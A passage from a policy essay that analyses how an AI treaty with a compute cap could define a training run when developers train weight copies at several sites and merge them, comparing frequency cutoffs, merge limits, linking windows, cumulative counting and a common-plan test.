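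By merging slightly less often so that its sites count separately, a developer can use ten sites instead of one, which lowers the loss by about 10% under data-parallel training. This is well worth doing as long as the less frequent merging raises the loss by only a percent or two.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in a policy newsletter, criticizes American proposals to identify large cloud customers on similar grounds, arguing that a published compute threshold gives people who want to avoid the rule "precise instructions" for doing so. A published interval would have the same weakness. Where the loss curve is flat, developers could stay just outside the interval with almost no increase in loss.

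No experiment has found an interval at which the loss suddenly jumps, so drafters can make avoidance burdensome only by setting the cutoff far above the intervals that developers prefer. Those intervals are mostly under an hour or so today, so avoiding a one-week cutoff would be more burdensome than avoiding a three-hour one. But the one-week cutoff would rest on much weaker evidence.

### Why a fixed cutoff could weaken

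Charles and colleagues' results suggest that larger models tolerate rarer merges, but Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite. In their tests, merging every 1,000 steps made little difference to a model with 160 million weights but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. Neither result settles the matter, because Charles and colleagues tested no interval longer than 300 steps, while Koneputugodage and colleagues didn't retune for longer intervals and trained their smallest model on different text.

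A cutoff in days would favour large models simply because their steps take longer. Charles and colleagues estimate 0.8 seconds per step for a model with 10 billion weights and 26 seconds for one with 405 billion. A site would take 108,000 steps a day with the smaller model but only about 3,300 with the larger one. If drift depends on the number of steps, a daily cutoff would be harder on the smaller model, although a treaty like MIRI's mainly concerns the larger one.

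Copies can also go longer between merges late in training, when the learning rate is low. The rule in *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning* (2023) quadruples the interval between merges whenever the learning rate halves. Charles and colleagues' runs end at 5% of the peak learning rate, so under this rule the interval would become 1 / 0.05² = 400 times as long. A run that began with merges every 30 steps, or ten minutes, would end with merges every 12,000 steps, or 2.8 days. A daily cutoff would count the sites as separate runs only near the end, when merging matters less.

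Even the 5.7% penalty that He and colleagues measured with this rule is equivalent to keeping about 31% of the pooled compute, or 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the ten sites.

Better algorithms would also weaken any fixed cutoff. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A 2.2% penalty, like the one in He and colleagues' run with 73 merges, takes about 1.6 times the computation to make up. A developer would recover that in five months at the slowest estimated rate and in about six weeks at the fastest. Research on merging itself could also shrink the penalty. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* already assumes that a tenfold longer interval lowers the efficiency of a model with 250 billion weights by only about five percentage points, although this figure is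 extrapolated from much smaller models.

### Capping merges or linking them

A treaty could limit the number of merges instead of setting a minimum interval between them. Copies might count as separate runs if the final model's history contains no more than five merges, and as one run if it contains more. The developer couldn't get around this limit by waiting an extra hour between merges. The limit would also track capability better than an interval would, if capability depends on the number of merges. But the fewest merges Khaled and colleagues tried was 12, and nobody has published a comparable figure for five.

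A rule of this kind has to count all the merges in the history of the weights, not just those between a given pair of sites. In one of Koneputugodage and colleagues' methods, sites average their weights only in randomly chosen pairs. After 30 billion tokens, this gave a perplexity of 15.83, compared with 15.52 for ordinary DiLoCo. If each of ten sites merged with one random partner a day, any given pair would merge directly only about ten times in 90 days, but each site's work would soon reach all the others through other sites.

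A linking window would instead count all copies that go into the same merge as one run. If the merged weights go into another merge within, say, 30 days, everything in both merges counts together. The treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions links explosions in much the same way. The ten sites would count as one run even if they merged only on day 90, because that single merge would link all 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

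The two rules differ most for a chain of merges. Wang and colleagues added the updates from ten separately fine-tuned copies to a model, one at a time. The model's score rose as they added more copies, and ended at the same level as if they had merged all ten at once. Suppose a developer fine-tunes ten copies of an existing model with 4 × 10^22 FLOP each. The total is 4 × 10^23 FLOP, four times what MIRI's draft allows for training after the main run. Merging two copies would stay within that limit, but merging three would exceed it.

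| How the ten copies merge | Cutoff of a day | Limit of five merges | Linking window of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Separate runs | Separate runs | One run, over the limit |
| One more copy each week | Separate runs | One run from the sixth merge | One run, over the limit from the second merge |
| One more copy every 31 days | Separate runs | One run from the sixth merge | Separate runs |

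The limit on merges stops the chain only after six copies, totaling 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, have been merged. It doesn't restrict a single large merge. The window covers both the large merge and the weekly chain, but a developer could still combine all ten copies by spreading the merges over about eight months. The main drawback for the developer is the delay, which could matter a great deal if other developers are improving their models in the meantime.

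A window also risks linking unconnected people. Suppose a hobbyist averages two downloaded models and publishes the result, and a stranger merges it with a third model two weeks later. All three models would belong to one run, which could keep growing as long as people kept merging. Someone could break the treaty by spending an afternoon merging models on a desktop computer, because of training that other people did. The American rule on bank deposits avoids this problem by adding up only transactions by or for the same person, and a linking window would need a similar condition.

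### The case for a frequency cutoff

There are three good arguments for a frequency cutoff. It gives developers certainty, because they can compare a planned schedule with a number before spending anything on training. It doesn't treat unrelated developers as part of one run, because thousands of people can fine-tune the same model without synchronizing with one another. And synchronization frequency affects how good the model is. When sites merge often, each builds on the others' work, and they produce a better model than any of them could alone, while sites that merge once after training from scratch apparently gain nothing.

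A cutoff does give developers certainty, provided the treaty defines the interval carefully. This helps an honest developer, but it helps one who wants to run ten sites with a separate approval for each just as much. Both can be sure that synchronizing every 25 hours is lawful, and an inspector who saw 86 merges in 90 days could do nothing about it.

The other two advantages don't really depend on frequency. Unrelated developers never receive each other's weights, so a rule covering any repeated exchange of weights, however rare, would also exempt them. The technical benefit also comes from building on merged weights. Frequent merging increases it, but Khaled and colleagues' sites still gained something from 12 merges. A daily cutoff would count a site that receives the others' work every 23 hours as part of the same run, but not one that receives it every 25 hours.

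A better argument for a long cutoff is that avoiding it would be risky. If the treaty counted sites as one run whenever they merged at least once a week, it would cover every schedule that has clearly worked for pretraining across distant sites. To stay outside it, a developer would have to merge less often, at intervals nobody has shown to work, and might waste 90 days of computation at ten sites. That risk could deter developers more than a small, predictable loss would.

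But the deterrent would last only as long as the uncertainty. Developers could test eight-day intervals cheaply on small models, and after one success they would know what they could lawfully do. Barnett's plan for restraining AI would restrict research that advances distributed training and other research that undermines compute thresholds. With such a restriction, a weekly cutoff would be much more likely to last, but governments would then have to verify what researchers were working on as well as how often sites synchronized.

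## Would a rule that ignores frequency work better?

If a rule ignored how often sites synchronize, a developer would gain nothing by synchronizing slightly less often. Drafters could count all the computation behind a model, or treat sites as one run if they share a plan. They could also regulate chips, training methods or finished models instead of defining a run. A compromise would keep the interval between synchronizations in the rule but use it to set a gradual discount.

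### Counting everything behind the weights

A cumulative-compute rule adds up the computation that trained a finished model's weights, including the weights of any copies merged into it. The European Commission reads the AI Act this way. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend counting all computation that directly contributed to the final model's weights unless it meets a clear criterion for exclusion. They argue that training methods change quickly, so a rule that listed techniques would need constant revision. A rule that includes everything by default would already cover new merging methods.

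The total still depends on how the rule treats computation that several copies share. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, makes ten copies, trains each with another 5 × 10^22 and averages them. Adding up the full history of every copy gives

10 × (5 × 10^23 + 5 × 10^22) = 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Counting each operation once gives

5 × 10^23 + 10 × (5 × 10^22) = 10^24 FLOP.

The first total is five and a half times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. The second equals the cap, which is lawful because the draft bans only runs that exceed it.

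Adding up the histories makes little sense, because the total then depends on how many times somebody copies a file. The developer could make ten copies of the base model, train none of them and average them. The result would be the same base model, but its total would rise from 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24. Real models would be affected too. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 merges three branches with a long shared history, and its total is 4.15 trillion tokens if that shared history counts once, or 12.15 trillion if it counts once for each branch.

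Counting a shared base only once requires proof that the copies share it. A developer who trained ten unrelated models with 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP each could claim a common base and report less than a fifth of the true total. A treaty could count the histories separately unless the developer produces a saved copy of the base and records of what followed.

Rules that ignore small additions also work poorly when several branches share a base. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training computation, because they found no significant general improvement below about that level. In the example above, each of the ten branches adds only 10%, so none would count, even though together they add as much computation as the base. Any such minimum should therefore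 apply to the branches' combined computation.

Even an honest count is imprecise. Developers can estimate training computation from hardware records or from the size of the model and its data, and Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest reporting both and using the geometric mean. Each of the ten sites used 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the second method. If its hardware records gave 1.4 times as much, the mean would be

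√(9 × 10^23 × 1.26 × 10^24) = 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP,

and a single site would be over the cap without any merging. An error of this size matters little for a law that selects models for closer examination, but a ban would need to specify one method.

A stricter version of the rule counts all the computation in a development project, including abandoned branches. Researchers who favour it argue that developers could otherwise leave substantial parts of their work out of the count. But under a hard cap, it would penalize developers for bad luck. A site that lost all its work after 45 days and started again would have a project total of 1.35 × 10^24 FLOP, although its final model had received only 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

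### Merging becomes the regulated act

Suppose two companies start from the same small base model and each train a lawful model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If someone then averages the two, the merged model has a total of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap, although nobody was training anything when the total exceeded it. A cumulative-compute rule therefore has to prohibit the merge itself or the use of the merged model.

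This is hard to enforce, since averaging takes an afternoon on an ordinary computer and inspectors can't watch every computer. They could, however, recognize the result. If they hold the ten sites' finished copies, which the draft by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty's technical staff request, they can test whether the weights of a suspect model fit the equation

w = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₁₀w₁₀.

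This equation has only ten unknown numbers and 10^11 weights to check them against, so a chance match is practically impossible. But inspectors would first have to find the merged model, and further training would gradually make the match less exact. The prohibition would work best against developers who want to offer the model to many customers, because they would need to run it on many chips in declared facilities.

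The person who merges the models may also not know how much computation went into them. The law could require publishers to state a model's total training computation and name its base model. Someone who relied on a false statement would then have a defence, though the merged model would still be over the limit.

### Ten copies are rarely worth ten times as much

The main objection to cumulative counting is that it can greatly overstate what a merged model can do. Erben and colleagues point out that merging two independently trained models may combine their computation without a proportional gain in capability. They worry that thresholds could discourage useful techniques, and note that some developers already routinely merge parallel branches. In the extreme case, ten sites that trained from scratch and merged once would probably produce a useless model whose total counted computation was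 nine times the cap.

But compute thresholds make no allowance for wasted computation in other cases either. A developer who chooses poor settings in a single data centre, such as an inefficient batch size, still has to count every operation. It would be odd to make an exception for inefficient merging.

Counting each operation once also keeps the overstatement small for the most common kind of merge. OLMo 2's total would be nearly the same if its developers had trained only one of its three branches. Large overstatements arise when copies train apart for most of their history, and averaging such copies often fails anyway. The rule is hardest on developers between these extremes, whose merged model is somewhat better than any single copy but much worse than its total suggests. European law might require such a developer to assess a model that turns out to pose little additional risk, while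 MIRI's draft would require the developer to do without the model.

### Asking whether the sites share a plan

Under a common-plan test, sites count as one run from the first day if somebody set them up to produce one model, however often they synchronize. An inspector who learned on day 20 that the developer intended to average all ten copies could stop the training without waiting for the merge on day 90. The test also would not combine the work of thousands of strangers who fine-tune the same public model into one run.

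The difficulty is proving what the developer intended. Ten copies with the same starting weights and a single budget suggest a plan to merge, but a developer might train them just to compare settings. A developer comparing settings would normally give every copy the same data, while one that wanted to combine the sites' work would have more reason to divide the data. But identical data doesn't rule out a plan to merge, because the Trajectory Soup experiments averaged branches that differed only in their settings or the order of their data. A developer may also have no plan to merge until training is over.

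A presumption would make the test easier to apply. If one developer trains several copies from the same starting weights and together they exceed the cap, the treaty could treat them as one run unless the developer promises in advance never to combine them. Inspectors could then prove a violation from the merged weights, without showing what the developer intended at the start. American securities and banking rules also use purpose to catch deliberate splitting, though without this kind of advance promise. However, honest developers would have to give up merges whose value they discovered only later.

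The sites might also belong to different companies. The researchers who propose counting a whole project's computation would also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. That covers ten companies with a contract, but it doesn't clearly cover a project like Covenant-72B, whose contributors could join or leave at any time. New York's phrase about people "acting in concert" would cover more arrangements, but there would be more argument about what it means.

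The same researchers would generally exclude the computation behind existing open models, so that a small company doesn't have to count the training of every model it downloads. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own ten copies, downloading them again and merging them, so the researchers suggest counting a developer's own open releases from the previous six months. That limit is reasonable for a reporting law, because a model more than six months old may no longer be near the frontier. It is too short for a ban, since the developer could store the copies for seven months before merging them.

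Excluding other people's open models from the count would cause an even bigger problem for a ban. A developer could take someone else's published model with a total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, train it for another 9 × 10^23 FLOP and report only the second half. A treaty that limits the total computation used to train a model has to count all of it, whoever performed it.

### A discount for rarer merging

A discount would count pooled compute in full when sites merge at every step and count less of it as merges become rarer. Its best feature is that it would have no cutoff to exploit. Going from 499 to 501 steps between merges would change the official total by a tiny fraction of a percent.

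*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* contains a formula that could serve as a starting point, although its purpose is to estimate efficiency and not to set a legal rule. The share of computation that remains effective at an interval of H steps is

1 − α log₁₀(H),

where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion weights and larger for smaller models. With α = 0.05, the ten sites would have these totals:

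| Merge | Interval (H) | Share counted | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 100% | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Every 2.8 hours | 500 | 87% | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Every day | 4,320 | 82% | 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Every week | 30,240 | 78% | 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Once, after day 90 | 388,800 | 72% | 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

All of these are far above the treaty's cap. Any sensible discount would count one site's 9 × 10^23 FLOP in full, so the rule would have to count the other nine sites at about 1% to bring the total down to 10^24. The discount would therefore change the result for ten sites only if merging were practically worthless. It matters more for totals close to a threshold. Twelve such sites have 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, over the European threshold, but the discount for merging every 500 steps would reduce their official total to 9.3 × 10^24.

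Almost no evidence supports the figures for long intervals. The formula comes from experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 sites, and fixed intervals above 2,000 steps remain untested. It gives 72% for a single merge after 90 days, although the average of copies trained from scratch would probably be useless. At 500 steps it gives 87%, but the 1.5-billion-weight model that Koneputugodage and colleagues trained kept only 16% of its pooled compute. The formula allows for larger losses in smaller models, but nobody has shown that size explains a gap this wide. The paper that gives the formula also applies a penalty for the number of sites, which is usually much larger than the penalty for the interval, so a discount for frequency alone would usually leave out the larger effect.

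To set a defensible discount, researchers would have to train models of several sizes, synchronizing at intervals from one step to the whole run. They would need to vary the number of merges, the number of steps between merges, and the number of sites independently. They would have to tune each combination separately, because bad tuning exaggerates the damage. They would also need to compare the results with training at a single site and with data-parallel training on the same pooled compute. Regulators would then have to repeat the work as methods improved. A full-scale test of the ten-site case would use 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the data-parallel comparison would use the same amount again, and the treaty would ban both runs.

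Other proposals for converting computation face the same lack of data. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying a run's computation by up to about ten when a developer builds on an earlier model by distillation or similar methods, so that a run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP might count as 9 × 10^23. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure how much computation these methods save.

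### Controlling chips, methods and research

Registering hardware avoids the question of what a run is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that registration has to cover small clusters because, if developers can pool them, inspectors must check that none is being used for a larger run. Even if splitting a run across 20 data centres made it 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it.

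A registry would be more useful if chips' locations could be verified. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a chip a coded challenge. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay before the reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance. The paper rates a registry with this feature as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, but today's chips don't support it.

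The ten sites are already registered under MIRI's draft, but an inspector can't tell from the registration whether they are carrying out one run. A treaty could instead limit how much training computation each developer uses in a year. A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team mentions regulating organizations as a way to avoid arguments about which computation counts. An annual limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop the ten-site plan, but it would also stop a company from training two unrelated medical models with 6 × 10^23 FLOP each in the same year. Regulating organizations seems better suited to duties such as publishing a safety plan, which a company can fulfil once for all its models.

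MIRI's draft also requires training runs above 10^22 FLOP to follow a list of approved techniques. Its definition of training methods includes "parallelism strategies", so the treaty's technical staff could leave DiLoCo and similar methods off the list. That would stop the ten sites from merging repeatedly at any interval. But MIRI expects the list to allow algorithms that existed before the agreement, and DiLoCo dates from 2023, so the staff would have to exclude it deliberately. Excluding it would hurt developers who use several data centres only because no single one has enough power. The staff could instead approve the method on condition that the pooled compute stays under the cap, but they would then still need a cumulative-compute rule. Either way, the list wouldn't cover a single final merge, because averaging takes far less than 10^22 FLOP.

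The draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into distributed training that would allow the development of superintelligence "outside of monitored facilities", and into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. These restrictions could keep merging methods from improving, which could keep any rule effective for longer. Deciding which research to restrict would be hard, because research that helps training survive broken chips can also make infrequent merging work better. To check compliance, the draft proposes interviewing researchers and placing auditors inside high-risk organizations.

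Barnett warns that these restrictions could fail if researchers moved to countries that are hard to monitor. If distributed training then improved enough to get around the rules on clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size at which monitoring begins. Lowering that size would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive, because inspectors would deal with many more small owners.

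### Testing the finished model

How often copies are merged matters to a treaty because it affects what the model can do, so inspectors could test the model directly. If averaging ten copies produced a useless model, it would pass however much computation went into it, while a dangerous model would fail even if it took little computation to train. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute prefers thresholds based more directly on capabilities, but accepts computation as a useful proxy for now and as one of several possible triggers for testing.

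MIRI objects that nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then it may be too late. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy. A government that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to convince its rivals that every copy was gone.

This objection is weaker for a single final merge, because the ten copies exist beforehand. Inspectors could test them and refuse the merge if any came close to a dangerous level. In the Trajectory Soup experiments, the merged model did only slightly better than a single run, so testing one run would have given a fair estimate of the merged model's performance. Such tests might be less predictive for merges earlier in training. They can also miss abilities that users later discover, as MIRI notes.

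*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as Erben and colleagues' study, proposes using computation to pick out potentially risky models, then evaluations to help regulators decide what precautions are necessary. This works well for laws like the European one. Under a ban, however, the compute threshold determines whether anyone may train the model at all, so there may be no model to evaluate.

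### Dropping compute thresholds

Some critics would abandon compute thresholds, and then it would hardly matter what counts as a run. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written while President Biden's executive order was in force, argues that thresholds conflict with the economics of AI. Computation costs money, so developers already try to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to. If the threshold stays fixed, falling costs push more companies over it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If regulators keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, and smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities without being regulated. The essay recommends relying instead on existing law, amended where necessary, and on voluntary standards for testing and safety.

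One of its examples is a merged model from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which used an evolutionary search to combine open models. The merged model did better on benchmarks than any of the originals and took very little new computation to make. This is a good argument against a limit on each run, but a much weaker one against a cumulative-compute rule, which would also count the training of the original models.

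Epoch AI points out that some computation adds much more capability than the rest, which is a problem for cumulative totals as well. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra reasoning training behind o1 used less than 10% as much computation as GPT-4o's pretraining. Two models with the same total could therefore differ greatly in ability even if neither involved any merging. Epoch AI still thinks computation can help regulators choose which models to examine.

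The deeper disagreement is about whether governments should be able to stop training in advance. Standards and liability mostly deal with existing models or past harm, which doesn't help someone who thinks the first superintelligent model could be fatal. Hyperdimensional rejects that kind of control, and argues in a later essay that policymakers should assume they don't control AI and prepare institutions to cope with it. But the earlier essay would accept reporting requirements for frontier-scale training, and a company filing such a report would still need to know whether ten merged copies count together.

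### A combined rule for the ten sites

For a treaty with a hard cap, drafters could combine cumulative counting with a common-plan test. In plain words, the rule might read:

> A model's training total is all the computation used to train its weights and any weights combined to make them. Each operation counts once, whoever performed it and however often the copies merged. Nobody may train a model beyond the limit, combine weights into a model whose total exceeds the limit, or knowingly use such a model. If one developer, or several acting together, train copies in order to combine them, the copies count as one training run from the start. Developers are presumed to have this purpose if the copies have the same starting weights and a joint total above the limit, unless they promise in advance not to combine them. Anyone who publishes weights must state their training total and the models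 they came from. For models that existed before the treaty, only later computation counts, and the lower limit for such training applies to all of it together.

The developer with ten sites would get these results:

| What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Merges at every step, every day or every month | One run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which inspectors must refuse |
| Plans one merge after day 90 | The same |
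| Promises not to merge, and keeps the promise | Ten lawful runs |
| Promises not to merge, then averages two copies | Unlawful merge, with a total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tunes ten copies of a pre-treaty model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP each, then merges them | Nine times the limit for such training |

If the developer went ahead without approval, the pooled compute would exceed the cap after day 10. For a planned final merge, inspectors would therefore have 80 days to discover the violation instead of an afternoon. They would still need evidence of the plan or of a broken promise.

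The fourth row shows a drawback of the rule, which would ban an average of two copies even if it were hardly better than either one. A treaty could let inspectors grant exceptions after testing the copies, and MIRI's draft already allows exceptions for activities its technical staff consider safe.

The rule doesn't cover an ensemble of the ten copies, or an eleventh model trained on the copies' text, because neither combines weights. The rule could also count the computation behind every model that supplies training text, but so much text online now comes from AI that almost any new model's total might be enormous. Inspectors would instead have to test what the ensemble or the eleventh model can do.
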